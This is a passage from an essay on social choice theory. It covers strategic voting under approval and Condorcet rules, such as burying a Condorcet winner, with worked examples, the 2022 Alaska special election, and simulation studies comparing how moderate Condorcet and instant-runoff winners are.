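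Bouton and Castanheira give an example in which fear of one candidate defeats the majority's favorite under approval voting. A is the favorite of 55% of voters, B of 5% and C of 40%. A's supporters also approve B, to stop C, but B's supporters approve only B. B wins with 60% to A's 55%, although A would beat either rival head-to-head if C's supporters don't care which of the other two wins. No supporter of A wants to withdraw her approval of B, because her ballot is far more likely to break a tie between B and C than one between A and B.

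In their model, B's supporters can do this if they make up more than

1 − 2√(c(1 − c))

of the electorate, where c is C's share. That is about 2% when C has 40% of the voters and 20% when C has 20%. The more serious the threat from C, the smaller the camp that can exploit its allies.

Bouton and Castanheira are nevertheless optimistic about approval voting, because they think few people are firmly committed to one of two allied candidates. In their main model, the allied voters want the same things and disagree only about which candidate would deliver them, and each admits that the others could be right. Suppose A and B are the allied candidates and A is the better one. A is the favorite of 36% of voters, B of 24% and C of 40%. In the only equilibrium, about 57% of each allied camp approves both A and B, so A wins with 49.7% to B's 44.5% and C's 40%. If all voters had approved only their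 favorite, C would have won. The result is encouraging for a party whose members disagree about who would govern best, but less so for two factions that distrust each other.

Other theorists have found equilibria under approval voting with worse results. Myerson and Weber gave an example in which all three candidates receive equal support, so chance decides the winner. Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, show that even a Condorcet loser can win. In their example, three of seven voters approve only candidate a. The other four rank a last, but each approves only her own favorite, and each has a different favorite. Candidate a wins with three approvals, while the other four candidates get one each, and no single voter can prevent it.

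The four could easily defeat a by also approving b, the Condorcet winner. Brams and Sanver prove that a clear winner is safe from every group of voters who might change their votes to get a result they prefer only if she is the Condorcet winner. Sertel and Sanver found much the same for plurality, but under approval voting, people can elect the Condorcet winner while still voting for everyone they like better. Brams and Sanver argue that if the four won't unite behind b, a may be the more acceptable choice. Voters who dreaded a would have good reason to unite, so their failure to do so seems most likely when the majority's dislike of a is mild.

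### Burial under Condorcet rules

If voters rank sincerely, any Condorcet rule elects B in both electorates, however few first choices she has. Her supporters don't need to coordinate, and nobody has to compromise. But her rivals' supporters may try to defeat her by ranking her below a candidate they like even less, so that she loses a head-to-head comparison. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, call this burying and note that plurality, runoffs and instant runoff give voters no reason to do it.

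Fear of a whole party can make burial tempting. Suppose A is a Democrat, B a moderate Republican and C a hard-line Republican. Forty voters rank A, B, C; 22 rank B, A, C; and 38 rank C, B, A. The table shows what happens if all 40 of A's supporters bury B by ranking A, C, B.

| Comparison | Sincere ballots | After burial |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B wins 60–40 | B wins 60–40 |
| B and C | B wins 62–38 | C wins 78–22 |
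| A and C | A wins 62–38 | A wins 62–38 |

Now each candidate loses once. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, which is A. Twenty-three of the 40 could have done this by themselves.

If the Democrats bury B, they give up her certain win for a gamble between A and C. Suppose a win by A is worth 10 points to them, a win by B 6 and a win by C 0. They should then bury B only if they think the gamble gives A more than a 60% chance. If they come to dread all Republicans, so that a win by B or C is worth 10 points less to them, the threshold falls to 30%, which puts B, the consensus candidate, at greater risk. If they dread only C, the extreme candidate, the threshold rises to 80%, which makes B safer.

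The gamble can also go wrong. If half of B's supporters preferred C to A, A would beat C by only 51 to 49. C would then have the smallest defeat, so the same burial would elect C, the hard-liner. Even in the original example, C's supporters can stop A by compromising. If 19 of the 38 put B first, C beats B by only 59 to 41. B then has the smallest defeat and wins.

Alaska's special election in August 2022 shows how hard burial would be to judge in practice. Suppose that, under a Condorcet rule such as minimax, 25,000 of the voters who ranked Peltola first and Begich second had instead ranked Begich below Palin. If minimax measures a defeat by its margin, Palin wins, because she lost to Peltola by only 5,240 votes. If it counts the votes cast against the loser, Peltola wins. To predict the result, voters would have had to know which version was in use and how everyone else had ranked the candidates.

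Some Condorcet rules resist strategy better than others. Green-Armytage and colleagues tested 54 voting rules on simulated three-candidate elections, some of them based on survey data. They counted how often no group of voters could have changed the result to its own advantage. Apart from rules that let one voter decide, the most resistant were instant runoff and Condorcet-Hare, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses instant runoff. But in the example, Condorcet-Hare would not elect B if 13 of A's supporters buried her. There would then be no Condorcet winner, and instant runoff would eliminate B and elect A.

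Brams and Sanver prove that under any Condorcet rule, some electorates have a Condorcet winner whom a group of voters could defeat by misreporting its preferences. No one knows how often real voters would try this. Green-Armytage and colleagues point out that researchers have had no chance to observe the long-run effects of burial in elections under the commonly used single-winner rules.

### Would Condorcet winners be more moderate?

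Atkinson, Foley and Ganz argue that Condorcet rules would reduce polarization more than instant runoff would. They simulated elections in each state using the Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of more than 50,000 Americans. They placed 100,000 voters per state on a left-right line, based on how strongly people identified with a party. For each election, they picked four voters at random to be the candidates, and everyone ranked them from nearest to furthest. Across 100,000 elections per state, the Condorcet winners were typically much closer to the median voter than the instant-runoff winners, especially in polarized states. Tomlinson and colleagues' theorem also predicts that instant runoff protects moderates least in such states.

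McCune and colleagues repeated the exercise with less idealized voters. They placed people by how liberal or conservative those people said they were, then varied the assumptions about how people voted. The table shows the winner's average distance from the median voter across all states, with four candidates and an electorate clustered on the left and right.

| Voters' behavior | Condorcet | Instant runoff | Instant-runoff winner further away by |
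|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes and ranks all four accurately | 0.101 | 0.142 | 41% |
| Voters misjudge candidates' positions | 0.101 | 0.141 | 40% |
| Voters far from every candidate stay home | 0.140 | 0.182 | 30% |
| Some voters stop ranking at random | 0.129 | 0.152 | 18% |
| Voters leave out distant candidates | 0.144 | 0.148 | 3% |
| Misjudgment, staying home and leaving out distant candidates combined | 0.173 | 0.183 | 6% |

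Incomplete ballots explain the difference between the two studies. When voters left out distant candidates, they ranked only those within 0.26 of themselves. McCune and colleagues chose this limit so that about a third of voters would rank just one candidate, as in real American elections. A voter at −0.4 then leaves out a centrist at 0, so the ballot doesn't record that the voter prefers the centrist to someone on the right. When these preferences are missing, the centrist often loses head-to-head comparisons that she would win on complete ballots. The gap between Condorcet winners and instant-runoff winners closes because the Condorcet winners move away from the center, while the instant-runoff winners barely move.

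Less exact knowledge of the candidates hardly affects the outcome. It changed more than half of the ballots in four-candidate elections, but the errors mostly canceled out.

Condorcet rules kept their advantage in some cases. With three candidates in the same kind of electorate, the instant-runoff winner was 16% further from the median voter than the Condorcet winner when everyone ranked accurately, and about 10% further when some ballots were incomplete. In one set of Michigan simulations, the two rules elected different candidates about 35% of the time, although their winners were about equally moderate on average.

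In the combined version of the four-candidate simulations, Bucklin voting produced the most moderate winners in 29 states, the Borda count in 21, instant runoff in one and Condorcet rules in none, counting the District of Columbia as a state. (Bucklin voting counts first choices, then adds second choices, then third, until someone has a majority.) But the simulated voters never vote strategically, and the Borda count is vulnerable to burial.

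Which simulations are more realistic depends on why voters leave candidates unranked. McCune and colleagues acknowledge that a voter who strongly dislikes one candidate may rank all the others to make sure that candidate comes last. Condorcet rules will do better if hostility leads voters to fill out their ballots this way, and worse if it leads them to leave out everyone from the other side. McCune and colleagues see no strong reason to expect fuller ballots under a Condorcet rule, since many voters leave rankings blank under instant runoff even though they gain nothing by it.

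Candidates might also encourage short ballots. Palin asked her supporters to rank only her in August 2022, and 36% of them did. If about 8,500 more had done so, Peltola would have replaced Begich as the Condorcet winner on the ballots.

Both sets of simulations pick candidates at random, so they can't show how a voting rule would change who runs. Atkinson and Ganz argue in *Robust Electoral Competition* that a Condorcet rule would help most by changing who runs. If both parties nominated extreme candidates, a moderate could enter the race and win, and that threat would give the parties a reason to nominate someone with broader appeal. In Ogren's simulations, a Condorcet rule also gave candidates more reason than instant runoff did to court the voters most opposed to them. But the threat of a moderate entering works only if enough partisans rank the moderate above the other party's candidate.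 If they fear the other party but rank only their own party's candidate, the parties can safely ignore the moderate.
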